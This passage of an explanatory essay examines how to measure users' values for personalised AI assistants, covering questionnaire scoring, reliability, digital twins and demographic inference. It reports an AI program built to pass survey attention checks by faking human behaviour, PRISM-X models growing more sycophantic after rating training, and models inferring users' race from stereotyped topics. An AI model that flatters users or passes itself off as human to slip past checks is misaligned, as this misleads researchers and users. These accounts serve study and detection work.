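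Yao and colleagues found that the personal and community profiles were similar but not identical. The same people supplied both, so differences in who took part cannot explain the gap. For example, one Singaporean participant answered a question about whether a person should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight. When answering for the community, the participant ranked modesty first, followed by rewarding competence and keeping social harmony. When answering personally, they ranked competence first, then personal growth and being genuine, and left out modesty.

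The comparison of questionnaires used group averages, which can hide differences between individuals' answers. If half the participants think they are more traditional than their neighbours and half think they are less so, the two averages can be identical even though nearly every participant reports a gap. Similar averages therefore do not justify replacing a user's own profile with a community profile.

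A personal profile should therefore record the user's own values. Her view of the community can still be useful. If the daughter with the sick father asks how her aunts will react to her leaving, the assistant needs to know what people around her expect. But it should store her view of the community separately from her own values and treat it as one person's impression. Yao and colleagues warn that such impressions can favour the most visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people want.

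The distinction also matters for builders who use a language model to fill in missing answers. When Yao and colleagues asked models to play members of each culture, the results were closer to the community profiles than to the personal ones in nearly every culture. Answers filled in this way will therefore probably reflect a community's reputation.

Demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as cultures did. On a six-point scale, the average gap per value was 0.31 points between groups within a culture and 0.35 points between cultures. Some of the 0.31 is probably noise, because the averages of smaller groups differ more by chance. But it suggests that a national average would be a poor default for many users, even where the sample is good.

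Questionnaires also vary in how specific they are. Yao and colleagues took pairs of values where a participant had ranked one above the other when answering a concrete question, and checked whether that person's PVQ scores gave the same order. They matched about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The true connection may be stronger, because the short PVQ has only two or three items per value and a language model had to translate participants' own labels into Schwartz's terms. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity had 20 per cent of the total weight and self-direction 15 on questions about law and social justice, while self-direction had 36 per cent and conformity 12 on questions about personal life choices. A builder whose assistant mostly gives career advice therefore has good reason to add a few questions about work to the general ones.

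### Whether the same answer means the same thing

Two people can give the same rating and mean different things by it. This is most obvious when a survey is translated. For example, a portrait might describe someone who wants to help "his family". If the word for family covers parents and children in one language but also includes cousins and in-laws in another, speakers of the second language may hesitate to say that the portrait is very much like them, because it describes a much bigger commitment.

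Survey researchers check for this with tests of measurement invariance, which has several levels. At the weakest level, items form the same clusters in every group, so the tradition items, for example, belong together everywhere. At the next level, called metric invariance, a given difference in how much people care about tradition produces the same difference in their ratings in each group. Researchers can then compare how values relate to other things across groups, such as whether people who value tradition more also attend religious services more often. At the third level, people who care equally about tradition give equal ratings whichever group they come from. Only then can researchers conclude from a higher average that one country cares more about tradition than another.

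The evidence differs between questionnaires. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that value measures built from the World Values Survey fail the first two levels of measurement invariance outside rich post-industrial democracies. They also cite two studies that found better results, including metric invariance, for the short PVQ in the European Social Survey. These results are encouraging for builders who use the PVQ in Europe, but they do not justify ranking countries by their averages.

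An assistant that uses only the order of a user's values avoids part of the problem. If the scale labels sound milder in one language, so that its speakers rate every portrait half a point higher, the order stays the same. But this doesn't remove an error that affects only one value. If a translation raises ratings of only the tradition items by half a point, every user who answers in that language will look more traditional than she is, and the assistant's advice to all of them will lean the same way. Having a few bilingual people answer in both languages is a cheap way to catch this before launch.

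People who share a language also use rating scales in different ways. Some agree with nearly everything, while others favour the ends of the scale or avoid them. Psychologists call these habits response styles. Social desirability is a separate problem, in which people describe themselves as they would like others to see them. Few will happily say that a portrait of someone who wants power over others is very much like them, while almost everyone would like to be the person who looks after a parent. This raises some scores and lowers others, so it can change the order of the values in a profile.

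A user may answer more honestly if she knows that only her own assistant will see the result, and less honestly if her employer provides the assistant. A builder can also explain what the answers are for. If a user understands that exaggerating her devotion to family will get her advice meant for a more devoted person, she has a practical reason to be candid, which most survey respondents do not.

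### Answers written by AI

Online surveys attract careless respondents, so researchers screen for them with attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that a language model can pass these checks. He built a program that answered under an invented identity, with an age, education, income and home state, and kept a record of its earlier answers. It simulated human mouse movements and typed with plausible spelling mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

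Its answers to personality questionnaires were also mostly consistent, even on items with reversed wording, so consistency checks would probably not expose a program like this in a value survey. One weakness was that it never endorsed two items on a scale measuring the wish to see society thrown into chaos. Westwood attributes this partly to the model's safety training. If many programs like this filled in the PVQ, the public might look kinder and more law-abiding than it is.

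Westwood's experiment shows that such fraud is possible but not that it is common. A letter, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026), added that bot-like patterns had appeared in a reaction-time experiment with 39 people from Prolific. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that he conflates people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey when somebody gives them the link, and programs that remain undetected on a panel for months. The last would need a believable account history and have to pass checks on devices and behaviour, which Westwood did not test. That is a fair point, although one member of the team works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

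*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements so far, because the researchers first gave their 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. Some tests were useless because real people often failed them. Five worked well, including one that checked typing rhythm and one that placed instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five.

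| Source of respondents | Number of people | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small, and the difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be chance. Some of the failures will also come from people who looked up an answer or pasted in text. But the tests can also miss AI. One expert, who knew exactly what the tests were, built an agent that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1. Fraud of that quality was unprofitable, but it could become profitable as models get cheaper.

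A study funded by Prolific found lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The study used Prolific's own detection tool and recruited only participants with high approval ratings. Westwood objected that the company had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not examine the tool. But both studies found by far the highest rate on Mechanical Turk, which suggests that the platform a survey uses is a better guide to its rate than any general claim about online surveys.

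People as well as AI can give false answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in which people buy and sell survey accounts and answer questionnaires in a language they barely understand. False answers can distort a survey's results whoever gives them. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents who failed the tests thought it far more acceptable to use AI to complete surveys than the others did. Their answers made Mechanical Turk users seem much more tolerant of the practice than the people interviewed in person, a difference that was no longer statistically significant once these respondents were excluded.

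False answers do the most harm to value profiles when a builder selects unusual people, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did for their tests, because clicking at random produces a profile very different from everyone else's. Anyone who selects profiles this way should screen the answers first.

A user who finds 57 questions tedious may ask an AI agent to answer them for her, even though she isn't paid for her answers and so has little reason to cheat. Her assistant would then follow another model's guess about her as if she had written it. Free-text answers are probably most at risk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, a 2026 paper, reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This does not prove that they used a chatbot, but a builder who asks users to explain their values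 in their own words should keep the request short.

### Turning ratings into scores

Scoring the 57-item PVQ takes three steps. The system first averages the three ratings for each value, which gives 19 raw scores. It then averages those scores to find the person's general level, and finally subtracts that level from each raw score. After this last step, called mean-centring, each score shows how much more or less the person sees themselves in that value's portraits than in the portraits overall.

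Two people and four values are enough to show the effect.

| | Caring for family | Achievement | Personal safety | Novelty | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, raw scores | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mara, centred | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Tom, raw scores | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Tom, centred | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Tom rates everything one point higher than Mara, and after centring they have the same profile. This is the right result if Tom is just a more generous rater. An assistant that used raw scores and treated everything from 5 upwards as a priority would then give Tom three priorities and Mara two, only because they use the scale differently. Centring also removes arbitrary differences between studies. Poole and Jahanbakhsh number the six answers from 1 to 6, while Yao and colleagues number them from 0 to 5, but the centred scores are the same.

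The 21-item PVQ has three items for universalism and two for each of the other nine values, so subtracting the average of all 21 ratings would give universalism one and a half times the weight of any other value. Yao and colleagues therefore subtract the average of the ten value scores.

But Tom may care more than Mara about all four things, rather than being a generous rater. He would then agonise over choosing between a job and a sick parent, while she would be sorry for a week and then move on. Centring erases that difference. We cannot tell from the raw scores whether it exists either, because a person who cares intensely and a person who likes high numbers can fill in the questionnaire identically. The loss is often tolerable for ordinary advice, since the assistant mostly needs the order of one person's priorities. It is more serious if someone uses the scores to compare people, because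 two members of a couple can both have +1 for achievement even though one is much more ambitious.

A score below zero means that the person rated the value below her own average, but it is easy to misread as a rejection of the value. If her average is 5.3 and she gives personal safety a 5, her centred score for safety is −0.3, even though she rated it as important. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's main method, the instructions to the model can then list safety among her lower priorities. That would misrepresent her answer to a model helping her decide whether to move to a dangerous city.

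Centred scores always add up to zero, so changing the rating of one value shifts the centred scores of all the others. Suppose Mara becomes a mother and raises her rating of caring for family from 5 to 6. Her average rises from 4 to 4.25, and her centred score for achievement falls from +1 to +0.75, although she rated it the same as before. With 19 values, a one-point change shifts the other scores by only about 0.05, but a builder who tracks a profile over time should still check the raw scores before telling a user that she has become less ambitious.

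Subtracting the average corrects for how high or low a person's ratings are overall, but not for how widely they are spread. A third person, Ines, has raw scores of 4.33, 4.33, 4 and 3.33. Her average is 4, like Mara's, and her values come in the same order, but her centred scores are +0.33, +0.33, 0 and −0.67. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe a whole profile to a model, they sort scores into bands and count anything between −0.5 and +0.5 as "near average". Ines would have no high priorities, while Mara's first two values would be on the border between the moderate and strong bands. Ines may be more evenly balanced, or she may dislike the ends of the scale. A builder could divide each person's scores by their spread to make the two profiles match, but that would remove any real difference between a single-minded person and a balanced one.

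Small differences between value scores are not very reliable. Each raw score is the average of three ratings, so changing one answer by one step moves the score by a third of a point. Two values closer than that could switch order if the user answered one item differently on another day. A system that picks a user's top two values should check how far the second is ahead of the third.

In the extreme case, someone gives every portrait a 5, so her average is 5 and all 19 centred scores are zero. Her profile then ranks no value above any other. A system like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's multiplies each score by how relevant the value is to the question and picks the two highest results. Here every result would be zero, so the choice would depend on the programmer's tie-breaking rule, and the user would get arbitrary advice that appeared to be tailored to her.

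A user who says that every portrait describes her may have clicked through without reading, which is likely if she finished 57 items in a minute. She may also have thought hard about each one and meant her answers. The builder can ask her to choose between pairs of portraits, which would show her priorities if she has any. If she still cannot choose, the assistant should give her an ordinary answer and tell her that it is not personalised. Keeping the raw scores, the average and the spread alongside the centred profile lets the builder spot users like her and ask them again before the assistant advises them.

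## Checking a profile against what people later say and choose

Ana rated family highest on her questionnaire, although she had put her career first for twenty years. Careful scoring cannot reveal this kind of error, because her ratings were wrong before the system averaged them. To find it, a builder has to compare her profile with other evidence, such as her answers a month later, her answers to different questions, or her decisions. The match can be poor even when the profile is right, so the builder also needs to know how close a match was possible.

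### Whether people give the same answers again

People's values change over the years, and seem to change more in early adulthood. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses data from a German panel whose members were 21 on average in 1990 and in their mid to late forties by 2016. The researchers correlated people's scores in each survey wave with their scores in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that earlier scores did not predict later ones. For conservation, the correlation rose from 0.46 between the first two waves to 0.72 between the last two. For openness to change, it rose from 0.55 to 0.65. At 0.46, about two thirds of the people in the top half for a value would still be in the top half at the next wave, and at 0.72 about three quarters would.

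A 22-year-old therefore has more reason to retake a questionnaire than a 48-year-old. But it is hard to say how often either should retake it, because few studies have measured the same adults' values more than once. The systematic review *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* found 19 publications, covering 25 samples, that had done so with Schwartz's values.

Some of this movement is noise, because a person can change her answer just by reading the question differently or hesitating between a 4 and a 5. Researchers can isolate this noise by asking twice about something that cannot have changed in the meantime. *Personal values in adolescence and their associations with metabolic biomarkers in adulthood*, a Japanese study, asked adults how important various goals had been to them at 15 or 16. When people answered twice, a month apart, the correlations were between 0.56 and 0.73 for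 most items, but only 0.37 for "cherishing familiar people". These differences must come from memory and from the act of answering. Single questions about the distant past are probably noisier than PVQ scores, which combine several questions about the present. Still, the least stable item was the one closest to the value on which the daughter's decision depends.

Another way to separate noise from real change is to repeat the questions within minutes, since a person's values hardly change that fast. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* did this with ten values based on Schwartz's theory. In best–worst scaling, people see a few values at a time and pick the most and the least important. Their answers were more consistent with this method than when they ranked the values. A builder could use best–worst scaling for users whose ratings are too similar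 to produce a clear profile.

Recent experiences can also affect the answers. The best evidence is the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which reported values shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points after a chat with an AI and were almost back to normal by the next task. They split the 57 PVQ items into three sets of 19 so that they could measure people three times in one session without repeating questions. In a preliminary study of 100 people, scores on the four higher-order values from one set correlated with those from another at 0.79 on average. In the main experiment, 50 people talked to ChatGPT, 50 to Claude and 50 to Gemini, and another 50 read the fixed text.

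All three chatbots moved people in the same direction. Self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power, rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points compared with the readers. The mean-centred score for concern for others fell, mostly because participants' average rating across all values went up. They rated concern for others itself almost as highly as before.

While it lasted, the shift would have moved an average participant from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile for personal goals. How much participants liked the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted, so a builder could not find the affected users by asking for feedback. The chats took several minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time thinking about a dilemma may explain part of the effect. Whatever the cause, a questionnaire at the end of a conversation about a job offer is likely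 to make the user look more ambitious than she usually is. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation or checking them again later.

Concrete choices are unstable too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, and participants changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They changed it least when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and more often when some facts favoured each. People rarely ask for advice when everything favours one option, so the higher end of that range is more relevant to an assistant.

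Instability also limited how well an AI could learn from the choices. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers and tested it on choices it had not seen. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons, because we can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

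### The ceiling that unreliable measures set

Noise limits how closely a profile can match any other measure. Suppose people who truly value achievement more always work longer hours. If their achievement scores are partly noise and the records of their hours are incomplete, the scores and the recorded hours will still correlate imperfectly.

The size of the effect depends on each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between the people. The standard formula is

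observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the profile × reliability of the outcome)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the highest correlation a researcher should expect to see between them is √(0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.59, even if the true correlation is 1. An observed correlation of 0.30 is about half that maximum and implies a true correlation of about 0.51.

The ceiling differs from value to value. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the reliability of the 19 PVQ scores ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for universalism–nature. Against an outcome with a reliability of 0.5, humility could correlate at 0.54 at most and universalism–nature at 0.66. Weaker predictions from humility scores would therefore not show that people care less about acting humbly. These reliabilities are probably too high for a profile that a system will use for months,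 because they measure how consistently people answer the three items for a value on a single occasion. They don't account for a bad day, which would change all three answers together.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a user fills in her profile and makes her decision after the same conversation with a chatbot, the conversation may push both in the same direction and make the profile look better than it is. A fair test should leave some time between the profile and the decision.

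Correcting for measurement error helps researchers judge whether values matter to people's decisions, but it does not make a product more accurate. An assistant has only the noisy scores. If they correlate with a user's decisions at 0.30, it has to work with that correlation, even though a perfect questionnaire would have produced a higher one.

### Predicting a person's other answers

If a profile captures something general about a person, it should help predict her answers to new questions. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested this with World Values Survey answers from more than 93,000 people. They built a dataset called IndieValueCatalog by rewriting each possible answer as a statement, such as "I feel very secure these days". They gave a language model some of a person's statements and asked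 it to choose that person's answers to 39 other questions. The results below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 800 people.

| What the model knew about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% |
| Demographic details only | 60.3% |
| 50 of the person's own statements | 60.6% |
| 200 of the person's own statements | 63.5% |

The person's own answers helped, but 50 of them improved accuracy only about as much as a list of demographic details, and another 150 added only three points. The gain differed greatly between topics. With 200 statements, accuracy on religious values rose from 37 to 73 per cent, while accuracy on economic values stayed at 58. This is plausible because someone who prays every day gives consistent answers to many questions about religion, whereas opinions on income inequality and private ownership are less closely related to answers elsewhere in the survey.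 A builder should therefore test a profile on the topics users will ask about, because a good overall score may come from topics they never raise.

Researchers have built "digital twins", language models that receive a large amount of information about one person and answer new questions in that person's place. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies in which the people and their twins answered the same questions, and compared the answers on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular news article.

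| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer was to the person's, from 1 for an exact match to 0 for a miss by the full length of the scale. A score of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. Giving the twin all 500 of the person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no information about the person, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Its accuracy was not statistically significantly different from that of a twin given only demographic details.

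The correlations show a clearer benefit, because they measure whether the twins' answers put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both give a rating of 3, while twins built from all the answers might give 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

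Even so, 0.20 is a weak correlation. It remained weak with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best set-up reached 0.23. More capable models have appeared since, but there is a limit to what any model can infer if the 500 answers are not closely related to the new questions.

A German study suggests that a twin's accuracy depends heavily on how closely the test questions relate to the answers used to build it. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from answers to a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The correlation across people was 0.59. Questions from the same survey often resemble ones whose answers the model has already seen, whereas Peng and colleagues tested their twins on studies of entirely new subjects. Users can ask an assistant about anything, so Peng and colleagues' test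 is closer to real use.

### Why correlating across questions looks better

Some studies of digital twins report correlations much higher than 0.20 because they calculate them differently. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and check whether the people who gave high answers have twins that also gave high answers. The other studies take one person at a time and check whether her twin gave high answers to the same questions she did. This correlation can be high even if the model has no information about her.

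Suppose that three people rate four values, and a model predicts the average answer for everyone.

| | Caring for family | Personal safety | Novelty | Control over people | Correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for everyone | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |
| Lena | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Omar | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Ruth | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.45 |

Across questions, the average correlation is 0.78, because the model correctly predicts that most people care more about their families than about controlling others. But it doesn't predict any differences between people. It gives Lena, Omar and Ruth the same caring score, so the score can't be used to tell which of them would give up the most for a sick parent. The model is also least accurate for Ruth, whose priorities are the least typical and who would benefit most from a personal profile.

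A correlation across questions is somewhat informative, because an assistant does need to know how a person ranks their values. But before computing it, a builder should subtract the average answer to each question from both the predictions and the real answers, which leaves only how the person differs from other people. In this example, the model's predictions would all become zero.

Percentages can mislead in a similar way. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe an earlier study by Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews and reported an accuracy of 0.83 on a general social survey. That figure is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when she answered the same questions two weeks later, not the share of answers the twin got right. Dividing by consistency is a reasonable way to allow for the limit that people's inconsistency puts on a twin's accuracy.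 But a twin that knew only demographic details scored 0.74 by the same method, so most of the 0.83 did not depend on the interview.

### From values to behaviour

Predicting what people do is harder than predicting what they say, but the PVQ has some connection with behaviour. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* tested how well different value questionnaires predicted helping others, protecting the environment and mental health among 271 university students, and the PVQ did best. That is a good reason to choose it over the other questionnaires, but it does not show that the PVQ can predict what an individual user will do about a particular job offer.

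A single decision depends on much besides values. The daughter might take the job because her brother has just moved home, or refuse it because she disliked her future manager. Over many decisions these circumstances tend to cancel out, and the influence of her values becomes easier to see. Suppose a single choice between work and family has a reliability of 0.2 as a measure of how someone generally chooses, and the achievement score has a reliability of 0.7. The highest correlation to expect between them is then √(0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.37. The average of ten such choices has a reliability of about 0.71, which raises the highest expected correlation to about 0.71. A builder who wants to know whether profiles predict behaviour should therefore follow users over many decisions.

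A person's priorities may also differ between settings such as work and home, but the PVQ does not mention settings. *Revisiting the trans-situationality of values* notes that researchers tend to assume these priorities stay the same, although some cross-cultural work questions this. Yao and colleagues found that PVQ scores agreed with people's rankings on concrete questions little more often than guesses would, which is another reason for doubt. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which the values on a person's mind when deciding predicted her choice especially well, but a general profile does not record which values those will be.

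### What people reward in AI answers

The largest studies comparing what people say with what they choose are about AI systems' answers. They use PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries first rated how important it was that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then had several conversations, and in each one they rated up to four models' answers to the same opening message. These studies are only indirect evidence about value profiles, because the surveys cover qualities of AI answers rather than goals in life, and someone who ranks tradition first can still want short answers.

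Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. If people's ratings reflect what they say they want, someone who puts safety ahead of other qualities should favour safer answers more strongly than other people do. The researchers first measured each quality by features of the text, counting cautionary phrases for safety, and numbers and capitalised words for factual content. With these measures, people's stated priorities made almost no difference to their ratings, only 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance.

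The result changed when they measured the qualities by other participants' opinions of how safe, factual or creative each model was, instead of by counting words. The corresponding figure rose to 0.93 points. People who cared more about a quality did favour the models that others saw as strong in it. The first test had failed largely because word counts are a poor measure of what people mean by "safe" or "factual". A test of a value profile could fail for the same reason, because an automatic count of family-related words would be just as poor a measure of whether advice takes family seriously.

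Length had a much bigger effect than any stated priority, although the survey had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer than the others in the same conversation received 5.6 more points. The general priorities people stated did not show who liked long answers, but people whose comments in earlier conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ones.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model with no information about the individual was right 65.8 per cent of the time.

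| What they added or changed | Change in correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, matched with how others saw the models | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| How the person weighted text features in other conversations | −0.02 |
| The person's written comments in other conversations | +0.13 |
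| A better general model, without personal information | +1.11 |

The best personal information improved about one prediction in 800, while a better general model improved about one in 90. Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between people, for example in how much they cared about length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to measure those differences well enough to use them. When they estimated each person's tastes separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.02). A personalised system that learns only from ratings will probably need far more than six conversations per person, which is an argument for asking people directly.

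### Bringing the same people back after two years

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised models on the people whose data had trained them. Two years after the original study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned. By then, the share who used AI every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. When shown the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that they had written in 2023, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though nearly half made edits, mostly small, when given the chance. This suggests that general wishes about AI are fairly stable. But people tend to agree with a statement presented as their own, as Hall and colleagues' participants did even with opinions they had never held.

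Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Llama. The second was trained further on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants. The third had the same training, plus a component that learned from the participant's own ratings. The fourth was an ordinary model whose instructions included either the participant's demographics or a written summary of her preferences.

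| Model | How often participants chose its first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and the person's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Ordinary model with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's ratings. The individual's own data added about 1.5 points out of 100, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that personal information helps only slightly.

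The poor result for written descriptions is tentative evidence against value profiles, which systems such as Poole and Jahanbakhsh's also put into the model's instructions. The models given descriptions wrote shorter answers, which explains much of their lower scores. They were also small by current standards, and stronger models would probably make better use of a description. Scores also varied with the type of description, averaging 59 points for models given a summary of the person's preferences and 52 for those given only demographics.

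Kirk and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict each person's favourite model. They gave it the person's demographics, their own account of their values and what they wanted from an AI, and their four conversations. It was right 40 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The fair comparison is with people's own consistency. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, they ranked their highest-rated model first only 69 per cent of the time.

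As a side effect of training on ratings, the models scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy and 0.6 higher for acting like a friend, on a 1 to 10 scale applied by an AI grader. Users rated answers with either trait more highly. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher, after allowing for length. Specific advice had about twice that effect, so people did not want only flattery. In the conversations with real people, a more sycophantic reply also tended to make the user's next message a little more flattering and agreeable, and the reverse.

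This complicates any test that checks profiles against ratings. If a user wants honest criticism but rates a flattering answer highly, a profile that correctly records that wish will fail to predict the rating.

Participants found active methods of learning about them, in which they rate answers or state their preferences, much more acceptable than passive ones, in which the system draws its own conclusions (averages of 74 and 53 out of 100). Learning from chat history came in the middle, and people were least comfortable with systems using their physiological responses and psychological characteristics. A value questionnaire is partly active and partly passive, because users fill it in deliberately but the result is a psychological profile. Showing users their scores and explaining how they are used would probably make it more acceptable.

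### What a gap between words and choices shows

Suppose the daughter ranks family first and then takes the distant job. Her profile may still have been accurate when she filled in the questionnaire. She may have taken the job to pay for her father's nurse, her priorities may have changed since then, or she may have given in to pressure from her employer and regretted it within a week.

The mismatch shows that the profile alone would have predicted this decision poorly. Similar mismatches across many users and decisions would be good evidence that the profiles missed something important, provided the measures were reliable enough to detect a connection. Chen and colleagues' analysis is a reason to check the measures first. If they had used only word counts, they would have concluded that people's stated priorities are unrelated to what they reward.

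A gap between what people say and what they choose does not show that the choice is more genuine. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 young Americans who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When they assembled a news feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable posts, and were more satisfied with it than with a feed designed to maximise engagement. This shows that people can look at their own behaviour and decline to endorse it. The researchers deliberately excluded people whose words and behaviour matched, so the study cannot show how common such gaps are.

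A builder who wants to follow "revealed preferences" also has to decide which behaviour to count, because different measures do not always agree. In PRISM-X, the model that people rated highest was the one they would pay most for in 72 per cent of cases. But measures of behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first or wrote to most, agreed with their explicit judgements only 30 to 39 per cent of the time.

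Whether an assistant should follow what the daughter says or what she chooses depends on why either should have authority, which a correlation can't show. But a mismatch is a good reason to ask her whether her profile is still right.

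## Inferring values from demographic identity, and the risk of stereotyping

Asking the daughter about her values takes up her time, and many users will never finish a 57-item questionnaire. The builder already has her age, sex and country, because she entered them when she opened her account, and can pass them to the model so that it adapts its advice. Researchers call this demographic conditioning. It works from her first message, and guessing her values this way has some basis, because values differ on average between groups such as religious and secular people. If the builder tells the model that she is a 45-year-old Catholic from a small town, it may lean towards advising her to stay with her father.

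### Guesses that nobody asked for

A model may infer a user's identity even if the builder provides no information about it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. The user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or friends' jokes, and some topics were stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. The study then used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's likely group from the model's internal activity. After stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classed the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral ones. With Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent.

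Users would find this hard to notice, because the models almost never named the stereotyped group when the simulated user asked "What is my race?" But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stating an identity at the start helped, though not reliably. If the user then mentioned hobbies associated with another gender, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama's activity up to 38.6 per cent of the time.

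Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by pushing the models' internal activity towards the identity the user had stated. Pushing it towards "no information" made the models' answers mention the stereotyped group even more often. A builder therefore can't count on being able to turn off such guesses for users who have said nothing about themselves.

Other research has found that models also react to first names and dialect, and that the form of the signal matters a great deal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled race through a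 first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or African American English, and recorded how each signal changed the answers.

The effects of different signals for the same group correlated at only about 0.66, while the effects of the same signal for Black and White users correlated at 0.98. This suggests that the models did not apply one stable estimate of what each group needs. Names produced almost no average difference between the races, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals favoured Black users and others disadvantaged them. A builder who tests for bias by swapping the names in a prompt could therefore miss that a system treats users differently because of how they write.

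### What happens when a model gets a demographic profile

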